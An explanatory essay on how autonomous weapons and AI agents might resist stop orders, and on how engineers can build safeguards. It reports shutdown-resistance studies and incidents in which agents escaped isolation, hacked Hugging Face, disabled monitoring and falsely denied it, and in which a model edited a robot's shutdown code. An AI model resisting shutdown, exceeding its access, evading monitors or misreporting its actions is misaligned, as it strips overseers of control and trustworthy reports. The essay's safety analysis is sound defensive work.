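Designers can also prevent the missile from launching without approval. If approval comes half the time, the drone expects 5 points from leaving the link alone and none from destroying it, which removes the motive in Hamilton's story. But the drone could still have a motive to deceive the operator. If showing the operator a misleading picture raised the chance of approval from 50% to 90%, the drone would expect 4 more points.

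### Making shutdown neutral, or informative

A more ambitious idea is to award the drone 10 points for a stopped strike as well as a completed one, so that it earns no extra points by blocking the order to stop.

| Scoring rule | Drone leaves the order alone | Drone blocks the order |
|---|---|---|
| Points only for completed strikes | 5 | 10 |
| The same, minus 20 for killing the operator | 5 | −10 by killing the operator, 10 by destroying the tower |
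| No strike without approval | 5 | 0 |
| 10 points for a stopped strike too | 10 | 10 |

The last row assumes that every strike succeeds. If only 80% do, an uninterrupted attack is worth 8 points on average and a stop order is worth 10, so the drone does best by getting itself stopped. It might do that by aiming at something its operator would never let it hit. To avoid this, the designers would have to make a stop order worth exactly as many points as the drone could expect from continuing, and recalculate that number whenever the odds changed.

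An indifferent drone also has no reason to look after its own stop mechanism, so if its receiver for stop orders failed in flight, it would carry on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) recalls that when Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in 2015, they wanted a system that would tolerate being switched off, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Indifference provides only the tolerance of being switched off.

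Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the system uncertain about what its operators want, so that a stop order becomes useful information. Suppose a strike is worth 10 points if the target is an enemy site and −30 if it is a friendly one, and the drone calculates an 80% chance that it is an enemy site. An operator who knows the truth will stop only the bad strikes:

Attack regardless: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

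Let the operator decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The operator is now worth 6 points to the drone, which should therefore protect the link. This is an elegant solution, but it works only while the drone is unsure and the operator is reliable. Suppose the drone calculates a 99% chance that the target is hostile, and the operator stops every bad strike but also one good strike in ten by mistake:

Attack regardless: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6

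Let the operator decide: 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 ≈ 8.9

A system that is confident in its own judgment has an incentive to ignore its operator. This is most dangerous when the system is wrong, because that is when the operator's order matters most. If Patriot had worked this way and had classified the Tornado as a missile with 99% confidence, it would have had an incentive to override a crew that wanted to wait.

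A third proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, targets the system's preferences about how long it runs. It may prefer one ten-minute run to another, but has no preference between a ten-minute run and a twenty-minute one, so it has no reason to prolong its own operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way on small grids, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to postpone the end of the run. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths:

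Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

When a run can be one of two lengths, an agent scores 1, the maximum, if it chooses each length half the time, and 0 if it always chooses the longer one. The trained agents scored close to 1 and still collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes the agents much less useful. If the short run yields one coin and the long run yields 100, a neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. A military customer might not accept a drone that ended half its missions early for no reason.

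Neutrality about mission length also seems not to cover Hamilton's case. The operator in his story forbade one strike but did not shut the drone down, so it could have flown on for just as long. A system that has no preference about how long its mission lasts could still prefer a mission with the strike to an equally long one without it.

### Does a capable system have to resist?

Thornley has also proved a general version of the 10-point example. Under six assumptions, a system that prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and one with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Most of the assumptions are standard conditions for consistent choice. The important one is that the system's preferences depend only on what happens after it has interfered with the button or left it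 alone, not on which of those it did.

Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that it shows much about dangerous situations. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system could prefer to keep running in general and still prefer to stop when a person asks. An urgent request is also evidence that something is badly wrong, which should change what the system expects from continuing.

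This reply is more convincing for a language model than for Hamilton's drone. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing what people usually mean by "stop", but for a drone trained only to find missile sites in a simulator, a stop order is just an event that reduces its score. Thorstad is also arguing about catastrophes that threaten humanity's survival. He grants that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. A weapon that ignored a recall could kill many people without threatening the species.

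### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tested whether 13 leading language models would resist being shut down. It gave each model a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

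Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published the results in 2026. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task reduced the figure only to 67%. It fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

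Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's own model, and described the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* Its measure was stricter than Palisade's. Gemini counted as complying only if it immediately made the request that triggered the shutdown, so saving its answers first was a failure. The team ran 1,000 trials of each version.

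| Instructions to Gemini | Trials in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Shutdown may come, and Gemini must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials. The team concluded that the models resisted because their instructions to finish the problems and to shut down conflicted, and it was unclear which mattered more. If the models had a drive to survive, the threat to wipe and replace them should have provoked it. Many of their written reasoning steps also suggest that they treated the shutdown message as a possible puzzle. In the version that told Gemini in advance to allow a possible shutdown,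 89% of the trials where it failed to comply at once included reasoning about whether the message was part of the real challenge.

That is good evidence against a strong survival drive, but it is weaker as a safety guarantee. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, which would produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, about three machines in a fleet of 1,000 would resist. The team warned that its instructions might not work in a different setting, and some resistance remained when it tried Palisade's clarified wording.

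A commenter on the team's post rejected ambiguity as the explanation. He thought the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but gave explicit instructions more weight. Operators can forbid the unwanted shortcuts they think of, but they won't think of them all, and more training on long tasks may strengthen this kind of reasoning. Another participant replied that the results could be explained by models following instructions and trying to finish one particular task, though the results didn't rule out a more general tendency towards self-preservation.

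This dispute matters less for weapons than either side might suppose. Hamilton's imaginary drone had no survival drive and blocked its orders only so that it could complete its task. Google DeepMind found the same explanation for Gemini's behavior. The dispute still affects the remedy, because clear instructions should fix a model that is confused about its priorities, at least if the people writing them foresee the conflict.

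Thorstad also objects to drawing large conclusions from Palisade's results. Nothing the models did could have harmed anyone, it was one study of one task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear instruction came from a single model. These objections are reasonable, but the most capable models resisted most, so developers can't assume that models will automatically become compliant as they become more capable.

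### The robot dog and its red button

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a follow-up test in which a language model controlled a four-legged robot patrolling a room. The model saw through the robot's camera and issued its movement commands. A red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would switch the robot off at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated ones, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the relevant part of the robot's code. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

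Ten trials are too few to give a useful rate. The physical robot resisted in three, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so it may resist as often as the simulated robot or much less often. The trials do show that resistance isn't confined to text exercises about maths, and that a model can respond this way to something it sees through a camera.

They also show a weakness in the button's design. Pressing it only sent a signal to software that the language model could edit. A button that cut the power to the robot's legs would have worked whatever the model did to the code. Palisade presumably chose the weaker design on purpose, to see whether the model would exploit it, but a weapon's designers could introduce the same weakness by accident. The contacts inside the Mark 37 torpedo's gyro had a related flaw, though a language model can look for its safeguard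 and disable it, which a broken gyro can't do.

### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

Researchers had deliberately set up the conflict in these experiments, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that nobody had planned. During a cybersecurity test, its models escaped what the company called a "highly isolated environment", reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain material that would raise their scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited.

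OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* gives the company's later conclusion that the models had turned to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. This is the Tetris loophole on a larger scale, since OpenAI used a score to measure a skill and the models found a way to improve the score without the skill.

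But ambiguous instructions explain this case less well than they explain the maths problems. OpenAI's investigation of the break-in covered roughly 1,200 agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, but most continued anyway. One noted that the break-in was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent held back from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained.

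The danger in this case came from agents that persisted with a task and were willing to treat other agents' behaviour as permission. The messages that Axios quotes don't suggest a strong survival instinct. Some agents urged others to sacrifice their own runs for the group, and one was asked to accept "permadeath".

This last feature matters for whether many machines could escape control at once. Identical drones can fail together without communicating because they share a flaw. The agents shared a model but also exchanged messages, so one agent could use another's bad decision to justify its own. The published findings make it hard to tell how much the shared model and the messages each contributed.

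The containment was weaker than OpenAI's description suggests. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, told Booth that the environment wasn't fully sealed because the models could still connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often have no physical connection to the internet. An anonymous OpenAI employee said the company closely monitored its agents in ordinary internal use but not, by default, the models it was evaluating. Anthropic was also affected. It said in April 2026 that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered after the model emailed a researcher.

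OpenAI disclosed two more cases in October, both involving agents that disabled monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair because it applied an earlier instruction not to send messages, which was meant for a different job. Another removed a monitoring component while moving a program, so that the new version would match an example, and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

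The first October case fits the ambiguity theory well, since the agent stretched a real instruction too far. In the second, ambiguity might explain why the agent removed the monitor, but not why it denied doing so. A supervisor who relied on the agent's report would have thought the monitor was still running. For a weapon, a false report like that could be worse than an open refusal, because operators who know a drone has stopped obeying can at least warn people nearby.

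### What carries over to weapons

To resist a stop order, Hamilton's drone needed an objective that the order would frustrate, the ability to work out that the order was an obstacle, and a means of blocking it. Most recognition software in use today lacks at least the second of these. The kind of program reported on the Molniyas can misidentify objects, but it doesn't compare plans, and a drone without an antenna can't receive a stop order.

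Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, blur the difference between classifying targets and pursuing an objective. They describe autonomous weapons as depending on algorithms that classify targets, then warn of a "stop button problem", in which a weapon resists its operators. In their hypothetical example, commanders recall a unit whose objective is to "defend at all costs", and it keeps fighting because the recall contradicts the objective. A classifier alone could not behave that way, because something in the weapon would have to weigh the recall against the objective. Their warning is still useful for diplomats, who tend to assume that a person with a stop button can always stop the weapon.

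LaBossiere's low ranking of robot rebellion is still reasonable for weapons like the Molniya, because a classifier can't reason about a limit and get around it as OpenAI's agents could.

The distinction may not last, because language models are moving into robotics and military work. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The four who could use Claude finished their tasks in about half the time the other four took, and only the Claude team made substantial progress towards a robot that fetched the ball by itself. Claude helped people write the software there, whereas in Palisade's trials a language model directed the robot. Armed forces also use language models, and Anthropic has been in dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of their use.

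An army could create the same problem without putting a language model inside a drone. It might use one at headquarters to assign targets and routes to a hundred simple drones, each with only a recognition program on board. The drones couldn't resist an order, but the planning model might withhold one, much as OpenAI's agent suppressed the alerts to its security team. If a recall order had to pass through the planning model, that model would have the same kind of access that the model controlling the robot dog had. A separate radio channel from the operators to each drone would remove that access, provided the planning model couldn't change the software at either end.

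## Safety engineering worked through on an armed drone

An armed drone could carry many safeguards, such as a separate radio channel for stop orders. Engineers decide which ones it needs through hazard analysis. Before the drone is used, they search systematically for ways it could cause harm and for controls that would prevent that harm.

In this example, an army wants 1,000 reusable drones. Each carries two small missiles and patrols an area ten kilometres square at 30 metres per second. A neural network searches the camera pictures for tanks. When the network finds one, the drone sends the picture to an operator, waits ten seconds and fires unless the operator stops it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop".

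### Rating the hazards

In the United States, the drone's makers would follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current version. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to defence procurement, says programmes must assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons as part of the same process.

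Engineers list the hazards and rate the accident that each could cause by its severity and probability. One obvious hazard is that the network mistakes a friendly lorry for a tank. Someone could die, which puts the accident in "catastrophic", the worst of four severity categories. The risk then depends on how likely it is:

| Probability | Meaning for one drone | Risk if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
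| Frequent | Likely to happen often | High |
| Probable | Will happen several times | High |
| Occasional | Likely to happen at some point | High |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Serious |
| Improbable | Generally less than one in a million | Medium |
| Eliminated | The hazard no longer exists | None |

The standard also ranks the remedies. The best is to remove the hazard by design. The next best is to make the accident less likely or less harmful, followed by adding a safety device, adding a warning, and finally relying on signs, procedures and training. LaBossiere's proposal to leave robots unarmed belongs at the top. The US Army's message to Patriot crews about "very long run times" belongs near the bottom, and engineers should avoid relying on such remedies alone when people could die.

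These ratings are a poor fit for a "bug apocalypse" because the worst category has no upper limit. A drone that might kill one soldier gets the same severity rating as a fleet that might kill thousands. Programmes can adopt their own definitions with approval, so an army could add a category for failures that a whole fleet might share. The standard also counts only unintentional harm as an accident, so it would exclude a drone that killed civilians because its owner had sent it to a filling station.

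*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes the more practical criticism that the standard gives little detail on which precautions suit each level of risk.

### More control, stricter checks

Software is harder to rate, because nobody can look up how often a new program fails. The standard therefore asks how much control the software has. For accidents that could kill, it requires the following work:

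| What the software can do | Required analysis, besides in-depth safety tests |
|---|---|
| Act with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Act, but with time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Issue a command that someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
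| Only supply information, with no action needed to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture |

The imagined drone belongs in the second row. Its makers have to check its software as much as they would if no operator could stop it. If they skip that work, the standard requires the programme to record the risk as high, but it lets an official with enough authority accept the risk and become answerable for the weapon.

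Analysing the code also reveals much less when the software is a neural network. The program that runs the network may be short and easy to read, but the drone recognises a tank using millions of numbers that the network learned from pictures. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) says that a learned function may have no specification to check it against, and predicts that the usual methods of software analysis will become insufficient.

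Engineers also have to identify a hazard before they can rate it. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a CNA study (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), gives them 565 questions drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. One group of questions covers whether a mission's length or area could invalidate the planning behind it, a concern that applied to the Patriot missile system in 1991. But a checklist mostly contains hazards that somebody has already noticed.

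### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives engineers a way to find new hazards. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains how to use it on real systems. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists the handbook's four steps as defining the purpose of the analysis, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe commands and working out what could cause them.

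The purpose is to prevent particular losses. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) gives friendly casualties as an example for an armed drone on a strike mission, and the imagined army would presumably add civilian casualties. The hazard is that the drone is ready to fire at people its operator doesn't mean to attack. In the control loop, the operator sends orders by radio to the drone's software, which controls the missiles, and the drone sends back pictures and its position.

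A command can be unsafe in four ways, which the analysts check for every command in the loop:

| How it is unsafe | "Fire" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The drone ignores a tank that is attacking friendly troops | The operator doesn't notice that the target is friendly |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The drone fires at a friendly lorry | The operator stops a drone that is protecting troops |
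| Too early, too late or out of order | The drone fires before a friendly patrol has left | The order arrives after the missile has gone |
| Too long or too short | The drone fires a second missile at people helping the wounded | The order lapses when the drone restarts, and it resumes its attack |

The restart in the last row is easy to overlook, because a person testing the stop button would probably press it, see the drone stop and move on to the next test.

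The late stop order is worth working through with numbers. Suppose a picture takes one second to reach the operator, who needs seven seconds to recognise a friendly lorry, and the order takes one second to get back:

1 + 7 + 1 = 9 seconds

That leaves one second to spare. Now suppose the operator supervises two drones, both report a target at the same moment, and both are wrong. The operator checks them one after the other, so the second order arrives after:

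1 + 7 + 7 + 1 = 16 seconds

The second drone fired six seconds earlier. The radio worked, the operator was quick and correct, and both drones followed their programs after the initial mistake. An analysis that looked only for broken parts would probably miss this problem. The safest change is to make the drone wait for a "yes" before it fires, so that a slow answer leads to a missed target instead of a death. A hurried operator may still say yes to everything. The rest of this example assumes that the army accepts the change.

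The analysts then look for causes. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the handbook divides these into cases where the controller gives an unsafe command and cases where a command isn't carried out properly. A stop order might fail because of a programming error, enemy jamming, or an AI system on the drone that disregards it. STPA can therefore examine all three of LaBossiere's routes in one analysis. It doesn't give the probability of any of them, and its results depend on how well the analysts understand the drone.

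### Applying STPA to AI that escapes control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to classify ways people could lose control of AI. It examines a simple loop in which a human controller supervises a system that contains an AI, and considers how each part of the loop could fail.

In their example of a kill switch, the AI has different goals from the ones its designers intended, and obeys orders only when they don't conflict with those goals. The human controller doesn't know this, so the failure is partly due to the controller's mistaken understanding of the system. In another scenario, the AI interferes with the check on who is giving orders and treats its real controller as an impostor. The imagined drone could do the same if software whose goal was to continue the attack also decided whether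 a stop order was genuine.

In a less familiar scenario, the AI disobeys because it recognises that the order would cause an accident. For example, a drone might refuse to return along a route that crosses friendly air defences. It could be right, but an operator with a few seconds to decide can't easily tell whether the refusal is wise or dangerous. It seems better for an armed drone to report its objection and hold fire than to overrule the order.

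Barrett and colleagues also include human failures. A controller may refuse to switch a system off because too much depends on it, or an organisation may relax its precautions after a lucky period without accidents. They expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent when the AI is much faster than its controller.

They tried the classification on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it easy to apply. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since they were testing their own classification. They also report that Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found causes that less structured methods could miss. But they didn't compare STPA with other methods themselves, and they left out groups of interacting AI agents and deliberate sabotage by people, which both matter for a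 fleet of armed drones with an enemy nearby.

### What the drone should do when it loses contact

A drone needs a safe state, the condition it enters when something goes wrong. The Department of Defense's guide defines this as a state whose risk is acceptable in the circumstances. An armed missile is acceptable during an attack on a tank but not in a storeroom. A safe state can be badly chosen. In one of the guide's examples, the steering cable on an uncrewed boat snapped, and the boat entered its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have stopped it.

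Four safe states are plausible for the imagined drone when it loses its radio link. An enemy with a jammer could exploit all of them:

| Safe state | Main advantage | What an enemy could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and circle | The drone starts no new attack | Jamming protects every target in range, and the drone eventually runs out of fuel |
| Return to base | The army keeps the drone | False position signals could lead it elsewhere, or scouts could follow it home |
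| Land at once | It spends little time out of control | The enemy captures a drone and two missiles |
| Self-destruct | The enemy can't reuse it | A cheap jammer can destroy a whole fleet, perhaps over a town |

Holding fire is the best first response because it prevents a wrong attack whatever the drone does next. The other options determine where the drone ends up. It could hold fire and wait for the link to return, and if it doesn't, use its camera and inertial unit to fly to one of several recovery points. Self-destruction is a poor default for a drone carrying explosives. Under the guide, any self-destruct system should avoid harming friendly drones and leave no unexploded weapons behind, which would be hard to guarantee after a crash.

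The drone also needs to know how long to wait before it assumes that the link has gone. If it turns for home after two seconds, brief interference will end many missions. If it waits five minutes, it could travel:

300 seconds × 30 metres per second = 9,000 metres

That is almost the whole width of its patrol area. The army can avoid much of this dilemma by using separate timers. The drone could hold fire after one second without a link and turn for home after a minute. Holding fire disrupts the mission little if the link comes back.

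Regaining contact can also cause problems. In another of the guide's examples, a drone loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. If it carried out that order when the link came back, it might hit a friendly patrol that had arrived after the tank left. The guide recommends limiting how long orders stay valid. For this drone, a fire order might expire after five seconds, while a stop order should last until the operator cancels it, even if the drone restarts.

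### Arm, then fire

An interlock can enforce some of these rules even when the main software is wrong. The guide recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch. It also recommends separate "arm" and "fire" messages, which the controller must send in that order through two distinct actions. The two messages should not both originate on the drone.

Separate "arm" and "fire" controls would have helped at the Patriot battery where an officer meant only to make a launcher ready. On the imagined drone, "arm" would connect power to the missile and "fire" would launch it, so arming the missile could not launch it. The two actions would also need to feel different, because an operator who always presses both buttons together has only one safeguard.

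A drone without a radio link can't receive either message, so a weapon like the Molniya would have to generate both on board. The guide is advisory, and a programme can depart from it if it records its reasons.

Arming limits work much like the distance limit on a torpedo's warhead. The drone's missiles could stay unpowered until the drone entered the patrol area, and lose power again when it left or the mission time ran out. The guide advises operators to energise weapons as late as possible, so that no weapon is ready to fire if there is a short circuit or a false alarm before then. It also says that AI should not be able to defeat the safety features that control arming.

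### A monitor that can overrule the network

Some dangers develop in flight, after the missiles have power. The guide recommends handling these with a monitor, a small program that watches the complicated software and can overrule it. In one design it cites, from the standards organisation ASTM, a thoroughly checked monitor compares the drone's behaviour with fixed limits, and a simple recovery program takes over when the learned controller is about to break one. Engineers can test the monitor and the recovery program, or even prove them correct, without understanding the controller's neural network.

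The monitor must act before the drone reaches the limit. Suppose the drone is flying straight at the edge of its area and the monitor needs 0.6 seconds to react. In a turn banked at 45 degrees, the drone covers about another 92 metres before it is flying parallel to the edge. If its position could also be wrong by 50 metres, the monitor has to step in at a distance of:

30 × 0.6 + 92 + 50 = 160 metres

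Faster drones need a wider margin, because the turning distance grows with the square of the speed.

A good monitor also needs its own sensors and processor, so that one false satellite signal can't mislead both the monitor and the main software. These add weight and cost.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applied STPA to a neural network with this kind of protection. This is sensible because the monitor's own commands can be unsafe in the same four ways. It might take over too late, or give control back before the drone has finished its turn. Like any geographical limit, the monitor also doesn't prevent mistakes inside the patrol area.

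### A stop order that the software can't refuse

The operator needs a way to stop the drone that doesn't depend on the AI. The guide recommends an abort function separate from the AI, possibly with its own command pathway, so that one fault can't disable both the AI and the abort function. It calls this a "back door" around any AI function that would prevent the abort.

On the imagined drone, a second receiver with its own antenna could control a switch in the missiles' power supply. The receiver would check the operator's code itself, so an order to cut the power would still work if the AI called its controller an impostor. The main software would have no connection that could turn the power back on, so it couldn't defeat the order the way the model controlling Palisade's robot dog did.

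Cutting the power stops the next missile but not one already in flight, which would need its own receiver. The drone would still have to come down safely. For a fleet, the guide also requires that the operator be able to abort any single drone that ignores an order sent to the whole group. With 1,000 drones in the air, somebody would first have to notice which one had ignored the order.

The guide qualifies all this with the words "if appropriate and feasible". That is reasonable for an underwater vehicle beyond radio range, but it also makes it easy for developers under time pressure to leave out the abort function.

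### How much 300 clean flights can show

Suppose testers fly the drone 300 times and it never attacks the wrong target. If its true failure rate per flight is p, and the flights are independent, the chance of n clean flights in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

To see how bad the drone could still be, testers can look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

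Taking natural logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The real rate may be far lower, but the tests alone can't show it.

| Clean flights | Upper bound on failures per flight | Time needed at 100 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 days |
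| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 82 years |

If all 1,000 drones flew once a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about ten wrong attacks a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million flights without a failure, or 4.7 million if one failure occurs. The calculation also quantifies Barrett and colleagues' warning about lucky periods, since an army that relaxes its precautions after 300 flights without an accident has learned very little about how safe its drones are.

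Simulation makes 3 million flights practical, but the bound then applies to the simulated world. If the simulator models smoke inaccurately, the drone can pass every test and still fail in real smoke.

Separate safeguards offer a better way to reduce the testing. Suppose the drone's navigation software never tries to leave the patrol area in 3,000 flights, and the monitor catches all of 3,000 deliberate attempts to make it leave. Each then has an upper bound of 0.1%. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail on one flight is at most:

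0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The 6,000 tests support a combined failure rate of no more than one in a million, with more than 99% confidence, because two clean runs of 3,000 would be very unlikely if the rate were any higher. This method works only for mistakes that the monitor can recognise, so it does not help with the lorry that looks like a tank.

### When the bound stops applying

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions in which the drone will fly. Three hundred flights over one desert in clear weather test only one set of conditions, so the rule can't be used to estimate the risk of failure over other terrain or in bad weather.

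An enemy makes this much worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose a certain pattern of tarpaulin on a lorry makes the network call it a tank half the time, and the pattern comes up by chance on one flight in 1,000. The overall failure rate is:

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

The drone would then have an 86% chance of completing 300 flights without a mistake (0.9995^300 ≈ 0.86). The 1% bound would hold for ordinary flights. But if the enemy discovers the pattern and spreads such tarpaulins over lorries on a road full of refugees, the failure rate there becomes 50%. Multiplying the failure rates of supposedly independent safeguards can mislead in the same way, because an enemy's false signals may defeat the navigation software and the monitor at the same time.

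Testers can search for such weaknesses themselves. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how Uesato and colleagues looked for the disturbances that would most harm a learning system, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed. Such searches are well worth doing, but one that finds nothing doesn't give a bound like 3/n, because the enemy may search longer or more cleverly.

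The bound applies only to the program that flew the tests, so it doesn't cover a network retrained for an update. According to the Department of Defense's guide, changing a machine's decision logic after validation nullifies that validation. The guide calls for a switch that disables learning in the field, and notes that identical drones could otherwise start to behave differently from one another.

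Old tests still count for the parts that an update can't affect, which is another reason to keep the monitor and the stop circuit separate. The network, however, needs a new set of tests each time it is retrained. An army that retrains it every month and flies 100 tests a day can complete about 3,000 on each version. Even if it flies them all without a failure, it can show only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean one wrong attack a day among 1,000 drones flying daily.

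## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its revision

An army that retrains its drones every month has to decide how much testing each new version needs. American forces start from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress because it is not a law. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, due in early September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December.

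One of the directive's stated purposes is to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It therefore addresses loss of control, but it deals with one type of weapon at a time and has no separate requirement for flaws that many weapons share.

### Failures and unintended engagements

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's second version, defines a failure broadly, as a real or perceived loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended. The possible causes it lists include software coding errors, malfunctions, human error and degraded communications, as well as enemy cyber-attacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The list therefore covers the first two of LaBossiere's routes, faulty code and takeover.

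The directive's list of possible causes of failure does not include self-liberation, but the list is open-ended, and an AI system that blocked an order to stop would plainly not be working as intended. Testers also have to look for unanticipated "emergent behavior". The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

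An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The shooting down of the Tornado in 2003 fits this definition, but the failure at Dhahran in 1991 does not, because the Patriot battery never fired. The directive focuses much less on weapons that fail to fire. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

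This is a reasonable compromise for a weapons policy, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable error rate. Officials would have to decide whether, for example, one wrong attack a day by a fleet of 1,000 drones was too many.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already contained most of the main requirements. Several of the later changes affect how well the directive guards against loss of control:

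| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| If the weapon can't keep to the limits | Break off or ask the operator | The same |
| Enemy action to guard against | Loss of control to unauthorised parties | Any interference by unauthorised parties |
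| After the main tests | Retest changes | Retest changes, and watch for new conditions that call for more tests |
| Lost link | Semi-autonomous drones may not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

"Sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard than "ensure" but a more honest one, since no number of successful test flights can prove that a drone will never attack the wrong target. Both versions require realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Those tests should include an opponent who learns which pattern of tarpaulin makes a lorry look like a tank.

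The limit on area is a useful addition, but a drone without a radio can't get instructions from its operator at the boundary, so it has to break off the attack by itself.

The weapon's hardware and software also need protection against tampering and hacking, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. For this, the directive refers engineers to MIL-STD-882E, the standard for hazard analysis. "Interference" is a better term than the earlier version's "loss of control", because false satellite signals can divert a drone without letting the enemy control it.

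The duty to watch for new operating conditions would have helped in 1991, when the Army began running the Patriot missile system for days at a time. Under the 2023 text, such a change should prompt new tests.

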